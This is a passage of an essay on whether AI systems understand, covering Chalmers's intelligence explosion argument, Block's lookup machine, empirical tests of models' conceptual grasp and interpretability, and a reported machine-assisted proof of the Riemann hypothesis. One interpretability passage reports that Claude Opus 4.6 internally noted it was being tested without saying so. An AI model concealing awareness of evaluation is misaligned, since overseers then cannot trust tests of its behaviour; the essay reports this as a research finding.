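The formula does not identify which capacities amplify themselves. When Chalmers discussed the argument at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience parodied it. The teacher proposed that a "superteacher" would teach better than any existing teacher and, because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, would train even better ones, setting off a "teaching explosion". Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10 percent better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the limits of the brain would eventually reduce the gains. AI design may differ from teaching in these respects, but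 whether it does is an empirical question.

People would care about an explosion in programming ability mainly because it improved other capacities, such as the ability to do science. Chalmers calls the first capacity G and the second H. He requires only that H reach any given level once G is high enough, which is a weak condition. Suppose H is the logarithm of G to base 10. Raising H from 1 to 100 then means raising G from 10 to 10¹⁰⁰. If G grows 10 percent a generation, that takes almost 2,400 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise in G itself. Machines could therefore become extremely good programmers long before they were much better at anything else.

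Chalmers calls this kind of problem a "correlation obstacle". He expects enough abilities to rise together for an explosion to be interesting, but considers the question open. He notes that a machine doesn't need to have H if it can build something that does. For example, AlphaGo's programmers built a program that plays Go much better than any of them.

### Making things without knowing how

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He leaves open whether it is conscious, but his definition still requires some kind of understanding. The fields include scientific creativity and "general wisdom", and a machine that could not grasp explanations would hardly excel at those. An intelligence explosion might start with a machine that does not meet this definition. For example,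 a machine that was superb at AI research but hopeless at social skills might design a superintelligence.

Evolution is the best evidence that good design doesn't require a designer who understands. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) takes its title from a critic, MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett thinks the claim MacKenzie found absurd is true. A caddis fly larva builds a sieve to catch food that works much like a lobster trap. People who make lobster traps can usually explain the design, but the larva can't explain its sieve, which evolved by natural selection without a plan.

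Dennett credits Turing with a similar discovery about arithmetic. Before electronic computers, "computers" were people, many of them women with degrees, who understood arithmetic. Turing showed that a machine could do their work by following simple rules for manipulating symbols, without knowing anything about numbers. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension".

Evolution poses a problem for the singularity hypothesis because it took billions of years to produce people. Vinge attributed the faster pace of human progress to foresight. A machine that designed by blind trial and error would lack that advantage, so its progress would depend entirely on how fast it could run trials.

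Dennett thinks that comprehension comes in degrees and is made of competence, so his phrase gives critics of AI less support than it might seem to. A living cell consists of parts that are not alive, and he sees no reason why comprehension could not also consist of parts that comprehend nothing. As machines become more competent, he says, it sounds less persuasive to insist that they have no comprehension at all. He calls people who reject this view "mind creationists" and names Searle and Penrose as the best known. The label is unfair, since both regard the mind as a product of physical processes in the brain. A denial can also sound unpersuasive and still be true. But Dennett's view fits explanatory grasp well, because people can clearly understand an engine or an eclipse more or less fully.

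*Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* asks on what basis anyone can still deny that neural networks understand, given that they form internal representations and can even generate new theoretical variables. The philosopher Ned Block offers a basis that does not depend on how well a machine performs.

### A list of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He was responding to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father.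 Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

A more suspicious judge would soon have caught that program, so Block imagines a machine that no judge could catch:

1. A large team lists every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
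2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence.
3. The judge answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and again types what comes next.

The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team that built it thought of the pun. Block concludes that no behaviour, however good, is enough to prove intelligence.

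Nobody could build the full machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 1,000 words is

$10{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{4{,}000}$

and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom could store one string, there would be just enough atoms for every string of 20 words. Most strings are nonsense, but leaving those out doesn't help much. Block assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences. He also describes a more economical version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, which reduces the total to about 10⁷⁵⁰.

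*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) concludes that no memorising machine can pass the Turing test. Block had already answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. Both can be right, since an hour of free conversation is excellent evidence in our universe that a machine is doing more than looking up whole conversations, even though behaviour does not prove intelligence by definition. The machine might still combine a smaller list with some of Weizenbaum's tricks, as Block suggests. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that what the machine does with language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

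Block's machine is much less useful to someone who doubts the intelligence explosion. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man may win one game and lose the other, or draw both, but he always scores one point out of two, so he can look as good as the grandmasters but never do better than them overall. Likewise, the machine's list cannot include an AI design better than any its authors could think of. The machine could recite their best ideas very quickly, but it could not start a series of better and better designers.

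### When the list has to shrink

Any real machine that can respond sensibly to so many conversations must store something much shorter than the full list. Good had already argued that a machine should store meanings because doing so is more economical. Addition shows how much storage a shorter method can save. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries. A child who adds column by column needs only 200 entries, covering every pair of digits with and without a carried 1, plus a rule for moving to the next column. The child can also add numbers of any length, which the larger table could not.

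Compression does not guarantee explanatory grasp, however. The 18-year rule for predicting eclipses compresses a long list of dates without explaining any of them. A simulation of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon also compresses the list, but we can use it to work out what a different orbit would do. Explanatory grasp depends on which questions we can still answer with the compressed version. One efficient way for a machine with limited memory to answer many what-if questions is to store how the parts of a system depend on each other. This is a reason to expect very capable machines to have some explanatory grasp, though a large collection of rough rules may sometimes be good enough.

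Block considers a similar proposal, that a machine is intelligent if it gives sensible replies without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step in a problem multiplies the amount of searching. The proposal draws on the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described intelligence as a way to prevent such an explosion. Block's counterexample is a computer that simulates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It avoids this explosion because it solves the same equations over and over, but he thinks it is calculating paths and not doing philosophy.

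Block admits that he has only sketched his argument for this. It is also less convincing than his argument about the list, because the simulated philosopher could have an idea that no programmer had thought of. If the computer simulated an AI researcher, it would produce new AI research, and Block could still deny that it was thinking when it designed its successor.

### Ten decisions in the dark

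The best answer to the dilemma is a middle position: machines can do much of the work without understanding but need it for certain parts. They might write code and run experiments well enough, yet be poor at choosing problems, forming new concepts and noticing that a line of work is hopeless. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that a reasoning machine "cannot find its own problems". Unpredictability alone would not give a machine this ability, since dice are unpredictable too and cannot choose problems, though Turing suggested that a computer could be original if people programmed it to give answers they could not predict.

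The case for the middle position depends on how soon a machine gets feedback on its decisions. Suppose a new design involves ten decisions, each with ten options, only one of which works. A machine that gets feedback after every decision needs at most 100 trials. If feedback comes only after all ten, it may need 10 billion. Natural selection benefits from early feedback because even a slightly better eye is useful, and so does a programmer whose code can be tested. Choosing a research programme is often closer to the case where feedback comes late. Understanding why a design failed then helps a great deal, because one explanation can rule out millions of other designs.

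Noticing a dead end helps in a similar way. Suppose only one of ten lines of research will succeed, and each takes a year to complete. A researcher who tries them in random order and finishes each one will need five and a half years on average. One who can recognise a hopeless line after a month will need about 16 months. Ten copies of a machine could instead try all ten lines at once and finish in a year. Poor judgement would then waste computing power rather than time. There may be enough computing power to try ten lines this way, but probably not ten thousand.

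Chalmers discusses the problem of new concepts in different terms. A designer who makes only small improvements can get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers answers that designers can also leap to a very different design that looks promising. For instance, engineers could have refined the propeller indefinitely without arriving at the jet engine, but they could also work out that a jet should be faster. A critic can accept this and reply that making such a leap requires an idea of why the other design would be better, which the critic believes machines lack.

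This position avoids the dilemma's first difficulty because it ties understanding to particular kinds of work that can be tested. If it is right, AI will speed up research most where results come quickly and least where people have to rely on judgement. Human researchers would have to supply that judgement, so the loop could go no faster than they did. A lack of understanding would limit the growth but might not prevent it.

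Machines may be able to learn judgement, however. AlphaGo learned which moves looked promising, but it had many games with clear winners to learn from, and there is no comparable record of research programmes. Chalmers could add that a machine with poor judgement might still build one with good judgement if it could recognise the improvement. Human judgement is also less reliable than the middle position tends to assume, since scientists sometimes spend whole careers on ideas that fail.

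### A society with nobody in it

Even if the loop doesn't need awareness, the objection from understanding can still bear on whether its results would be good. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society more advanced and intricate than any today, full of economic and technical marvels but with no conscious beings to benefit from them. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. He also worries that economic competition might eliminate consciousness, since it may not be the most productive way to organise a mind.

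The machines in such a society might find the correct theory of quantum gravity, but no one would have the experience of seeing that it was true. If Searle is right that real motives require consciousness, the machines would not care about the theory. He used that claim to argue that computers would not set out to destroy us, but it also makes a world where they had replaced us seem worse, because nothing would matter to anyone there.

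Chalmers notes that there is a case for calling such a replacement objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Someone who thinks that value depends on experience would first want to know whether the machines had any. Chalmers believes that a machine with the same internal computational structure as a human brain would be conscious too. This gives reason to think that faithful copies of people would be conscious, but less reason to think so of machines that had redesigned themselves for a hundred generations, since they might have very little of that structure left. Even if they talked about their experiences as people do, that wouldn't show they were conscious, because Block's machine could do the same by reading from its list.

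The future would be empty only if people also disappeared. If they survived alongside unconscious machines, they could still enjoy the cures and the new physics, even if nobody could follow how the machines had found them.

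## Tests of whether current AI models understand

If machines lack explanatory understanding, they should fail at tasks that a system with it could do. Researchers long disagreed about whether to expect such failures from language models. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in the field, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 percent disagreed, according to a 2023 review by Melanie Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer.

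Experimenters have since turned to narrower questions. To test explanatory grasp, they ask whether a model can apply a concept that it defines correctly, or whether a network that predicts the orbits of planets uses the law of gravity. Tests with pictures provide some evidence about perceptual grounding, and studies of a network's internal workings provide limited evidence about meaning.

### Defining a sonnet and writing one

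A teacher cannot check every haiku a student might write, so she tests the student's understanding with a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this works because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A correct definition therefore rules out most of the mistakes a person is likely to make.

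They put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" for the concept if

$f \in F \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$

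Keystone questions are chosen so that a person who answers them all correctly must have interpreted the concept correctly. But a language model's interpretation may be one that no person would have, so the model can answer them all correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could define and apply 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example of their own, or edit one so that it fitted or stopped fitting. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly but completed a poem with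 a word that did not rhyme, then acknowledged that it did not rhyme.

Even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40 percent of the production tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. They also misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples. The reported rate for judging examples is 0.55 because a model could get half of those answers right by guessing, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1.

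The main weakness of the study by Mancoridis and colleagues is that no group of people did the same tasks. The researchers judged from examples that a person who understood the concept would not make the same mistakes, which is plainly true of some of them. But many people can define a sonnet and then write a line with eleven syllables, and without a human error rate we can't tell how much of the 40 percent is peculiar to machines.

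Another of their experiments avoids part of this problem by comparing each model with itself. The model produced either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, and later had to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Developers had trained both to reason at length before answering, and the low scores suggest that the incoherence belonged to particular models rather than to language models in general. A consistent model can still be wrong, however, and DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 percent of the editing tasks.

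The researchers also had models write new questions, answer them and mark the answers. The marks were wrong or inconsistent about 31 percent of the time, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. But a single slip at either stage counts as misunderstanding, even one that a tired person might make. In their example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then failed to accept its own answer.

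### Orbits without gravity

The list of past eclipses in the first section of this report gave good predictions but no explanation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network could do the same. They trained a network with 109 million adjustable connections to predict each planet's next position, using 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. On solar systems that were not in the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

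Kepler could predict orbits as well. Newton's advance was to explain them with a law that also applies to tides and falling apples:

$F = G\,\dfrac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the force on a planet. They then had a computer search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers.

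They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance between the bodies. As a check, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then recovered Newton's law every time.

One objection is that the network could have learned very little about planetary masses from the orbits, although the force depends on them. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path round a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. The experiment controlled for much of this, because the researchers supplied the force at two points on every test orbit, which accounted for the masses and left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses.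 The formula that best fit its answers was $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which does not resemble the law of gravity.

Networks trained on records of the board game Othello almost always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues retrained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The network had apparently kept enough information about the board to predict the next move but lost some of the rest.

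Another task was to say which colour had more pieces on the board. A network that had first learned to predict moves from game records got this right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for an identical network that started from scratch. Learning to predict moves had still taught the first network something useful about the board, though not the whole position.

Large language models, by contrast, were trained on text that states Newton's law many times. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, labeled only as an "outcome". Each model had to fill in the missing values. In the published example, the planet ends up about 5 percent closer to its sun, so the force should rise by about 11 percent. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

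Any of the three models could have recited the law. A physics student who can recite it but doesn't think of it when given a table of positions and unexplained numbers has a gap in understanding, which good examiners look for. However, the test covered only five solar systems and had no human comparison, and each model had to write out hundreds of small numbers, which could have introduced other kinds of errors.

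The main experiment is better evidence, but it shows only that nearly perfect prediction does not guarantee a grasp of the explanation. It doesn't show that a neural network cannot learn Newton's law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work by Lemos and others in which a network did recover that law from orbital data, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into its structure.

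### Games without instructions

Unlike Vafa's network, which had millions of examples and did not need to find the rule behind them, a player of ARC-AGI-3 has only a handful and cannot make progress without the rule. Chollet (2026) describes the test as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, in which the player has to explore, infer the goal and plan. The games do not depend on language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

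OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the score of 62.7 percent in a set-up where the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9 percent in a second set-up, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions.

The difference seems to be mostly due to memory. Astra scored 96.7 percent when its hidden reasoning was preserved, even at the lowest setting for reasoning effort. When the reasoning wasn't preserved, it scored 62.7 percent at the highest setting. The lower score probably reflects difficulty keeping track of what Astra had already worked out more than difficulty with the reasoning itself.

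ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, to set a human standard for each level. The standard is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level, so people who gave up don't make it easier to beat. Astra used fewer actions than the standard on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. The organisers had wrongly expected that even an AI that solved the games would need much more exploration than a person.

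People are still far cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its participants $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. Astra's best run cost almost $19,000 for the whole set of games. If only the electricity needed to power a human brain is counted, a person's cost per game is less than a tenth of a cent.

Astra's notes record where the objects are, which control moves which part and what to do next, in a shorthand that Astra made up as it went along. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote a solver for a maze game with moving guards, along with a program that checked its predictions against what happened. Astra could find the rules of an unfamiliar case, work out their consequences and correct the rules when they failed, which is much of what Alison Hills requires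 of someone who understands. Critics who hold that language models can only repeat familiar patterns have to explain how Astra did this.

Astra may have done well because OpenAI trained it on many similar games, in which case only the particular games were new to it. Chollet would then attribute some of its skill to that training rather than to intelligence. The games are also small, closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize accepts that they lack the open-endedness of real life, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

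Other developers have built the search for rules into the system around the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho that writes a working simulation of each game, tries to prove the simulation wrong and then uses it to plan. In July 2026 it scored 100 percent on the public games for $2,986. But anyone can study the public games in advance. Tycho's developers also decided that a good player should build a simulation and test it, which is a fair part of what one would want a machine to work out for itself.

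### Coffee mugs and neon signs

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) collected 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, whereas most benchmarks are designed to find the hardest problem a model can solve. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another is the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. There are also written questions on topics such as simple arithmetic and cause and effect.

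The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five reached 100 percent when they had several tries to get each kind of question right, so they were able to answer every kind but did not do so reliably. In the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between the two measures was 80 percentage points.

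For the best models, a good deal of the drop is just what repetition does to any error rate. If someone is right 97 percent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of four right answers in a row is

$0.97^4 \approx 0.89$

A careful person who miscounts one picture in thirty would show nearly the same pattern, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't understand counting. The result matters a great deal for deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model understands.

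Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions in a way that makes the models look worse. They started each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means the scores do not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This suggests that the models' mistakes came mostly from misreading the pictures rather than from faulty reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short questions on tasks such as counting, reading text and following moving objects, also found consistent weaknesses in perception. It argues that researchers should establish whether a question is easy for people without reference to how models do on it,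 which avoids the selection problem in Kelly and colleagues.

A model can fail in these ways and still have some perceptual grounding. Someone who has left her glasses at home may miscount the mugs even though she knows what a mug is. Similarly, a model that can identify a mug in a photograph and say what it is for has some connection between the word and the thing, but that connection becomes unreliable when the picture is crowded. This is a serious defect in a machine meant to read laboratory instruments, though it would hardly affect one that proves theorems.

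These tests also cover only part of what critics such as Dreyfus meant by understanding. Dreyfus held that people know mugs by picking them up and drinking from them, and questions about photographs don't test that.

### The route from Dallas to Austin

Although a wrong answer can reveal a poor method, researchers have to examine a model's internal workings to tell whether a right answer came from reasoning or from a memorised list like the one in Block's machine.

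Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied "Austin". It might have met a similar sentence in its training text. Or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to Austin. They investigated in stages:

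1. They trained a second network to imitate part of the first in a more readable form. It has 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable topic, such as Texas.
2. They traced which features influenced which others while the network processed this sentence. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".
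3. They went back to the original model and interfered with it. When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

The last step is the most convincing, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California. But the researchers also found a memorised link of this kind working alongside the two-step route, so the model used both memory and reasoning in this case.

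Lindsey and colleagues also found a simple form of planning. The model had to write a second line to rhyme with one that ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Interfering with these features changed the rhyme only when it was done at the line break. This is evidence against the view that a program trained to predict the next word cannot plan beyond it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some of the features.

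The model's two-step inference about geography explains little, and an ordinary database could do the same with two lookups. The experiment is more interesting for what it suggests about meaning. Mentions of Dallas activate features inside the model that the researchers labeled "Texas", and these combine with features for the idea of a capital to produce the answer "Austin". Good identified the meaning of a statement with its effects on later thoughts, and the researchers could observe and alter such effects. Searle would reply that the features are more symbols and that the label "Texas" is the researchers' own. Interfering with the features cannot settle that disagreement, because both sides would predict that replacing the Texas features with California ones changes the answer to "Sacramento".

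Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture of what the model was doing for about a quarter of the sentences they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They estimate that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what goes on in the model. They present them as proof that such mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common the mechanisms are.

### How much of a network people can read

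Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at a complete account of how neural networks work. In December 2026 it announced that it now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. So for now, nobody can inspect a leading model and list what it understands.

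Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that the neurons of large language models are much easier to interpret than most researchers had believed. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that each neuron, taken in its positive or negative direction, has one main function in roughly 90 percent of cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but some of the excitement about it excessive. A list of what the parts do would be a large step forward, but it would not explain how the parts combine to answer a hard question.

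Another approach is to translate a network's activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a model. One turns a snapshot of the activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt snapshot accurate. Using this method, they found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented internally that it was being tested without mentioning it.

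The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so they can read well and still mislead. The researchers therefore checked their main findings by other means.

Such tools matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. This complicates testing explanatory grasp by asking a model to explain itself, because a correct explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

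### Old results and new models

The models in the 2025 experiments are far behind those of December 2026. Newer results on related questions come from different tests.

| Finding from 2025 | What the researchers tested | Related result from 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models define a concept and then misapply it (Mancoridis and colleagues) | Seven language models from 2024 and early 2025 | The best models can do easy tasks but do not do them every time (Kelly and colleagues) | No definitions, and mostly visual errors |
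| Accurate prediction without the underlying law (Vafa and colleagues) | Small networks trained on orbits and games, with a brief test of three language models | GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games and used them (ARC Prize) | A far larger model, and much simpler rules |
| Several steps of inference inside the network (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without written reasoning (Lindsey) | Measures success and does not trace the mechanism |

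The newer models give the most support to the third finding, since it is hard to see how a model could solve more problems silently without doing more inference internally. They give some support to the first, because models are still inconsistent in 2026, though the best are now inconsistent on only a few percent of easy questions. The 40 percent failure rate applies to models of GPT-4o's generation, so critics should not quote it as a description of current systems.

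Unlike the orbit experiment, Astra's notes are evidence that a model can grasp underlying laws, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. The two results are compatible. A network trained only to predict the next position has little need for a law, but a player who must reach a goal in an unknown game in as few moves as possible needs one badly. If this explains the difference, explanatory grasp depends heavily on the training and the task, and one system's failure is a poor guide to how others will do.

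### Seeing without knowing that one sees

None of these experiments shows whether a model is aware of anything. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can point accurately at objects they say they cannot see. Researchers learn that something is missing only because the patients tell them. A language model's reports about its own experience are too unreliable to serve as this kind of evidence.

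Examining a model's internal workings does not avoid the problem. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a study that Anthropic published in July 2026 found that Claude has a small, privileged set of internal representations that it can report on, control and reason with, in addition to a much larger amount of automatic processing. The study's title calls this set a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

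Someone who accepts Baars's theory and applies it to machines could count the finding as evidence that Claude is conscious. But Block distinguishes two senses of consciousness. Information is conscious in the first sense if a system can use it freely for reasoning, speech and action, and in the second if there is something it is like to have it. The study concerns the first. Inferring the second requires a further premise, such as Chalmers's view that the right computational structure is enough for experience. Searle rejects that view, and no measurement of the structure can show which of them is right.

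A model's failure to count the mugs in a picture doesn't show that it can't see them, since a person who miscounts them still sees them. A model that counted every mug correctly might still be like the patient with blindsight, who responds to objects without consciously seeing them.

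## What AI's mathematical discoveries show about knowledge without understanding

Mathematics is the clearest case of knowledge growing faster than human understanding, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone can explain it. An AI proof raises the questions of whether people now know that the theorem is true, whether any of them understands why it is true, and whether the machine understands why. In the autumn of 2026, the answers to these questions often differed.

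### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann had proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s above 1 is the sum

$\zeta(s) = 1 + \dfrac{1}{2^s} + \dfrac{1}{3^s} + \dfrac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$

and which mathematicians extend to the complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, the function is zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to x always stays close to a smooth estimate called li(x). For x of at least 2,657,

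$\left|\,\text{number of primes up to } x - \mathrm{li}(x)\,\right| < \dfrac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The formula limits the error in the estimate li(x) to about 1.1 million at that point, and the actual error is 38,263. People had counted the primes that far without Claude, but the proof shows that the formula also holds for every larger x.

Alpöge built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov had worked on a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. His method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If a polynomial of degree 1,200 has a zero repeated ten times at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most 120 solutions. Mathematicians check for repeated zeros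 by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge used a chain of transformations instead, each of which serves as one repetition. Claude worked out that a sum covering the primes up to X needs a chain of √X transformations, which is a million when X is a trillion.

Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He released about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Reading the code at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take a person sixteen years. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent program checked it in less than 28 minutes.

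The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes most of the checks below. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein checked for hidden assumptions in his own tests.

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The code proves some other statement | Two programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis |
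| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The proof relies on a hidden assumption | The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| The checking program has a bug | Several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

None of this required anyone to follow the proof, but people did have to understand the statement, because a computer can't check whether a line of code expresses what Riemann meant. Mathlib already contained a formal statement, and experts had vetted it before Claude proved it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that statement.

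Much like the man in Searle's room, the checker compares symbols with rules without understanding what a prime is. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* considers the worry that one computer is checking another's work, and answers that Lean's checker is rigid and literal, while an AI model is statistical. Mathematicians trust the checker because it doesn't need to understand a proof to check it.

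On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. It is more than 200 times shorter, and the imaginary reader could finish it in about 26 days. All six checkers that Rubinstein's team ran had accepted it by the following day.

### What people have learned from the proof

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. They wanted a proof mainly for the ideas it would contain. The article quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said in March that people value such problems partly because they expect the solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

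By early December they had learned little about those ideas. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, told reporters much the same. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

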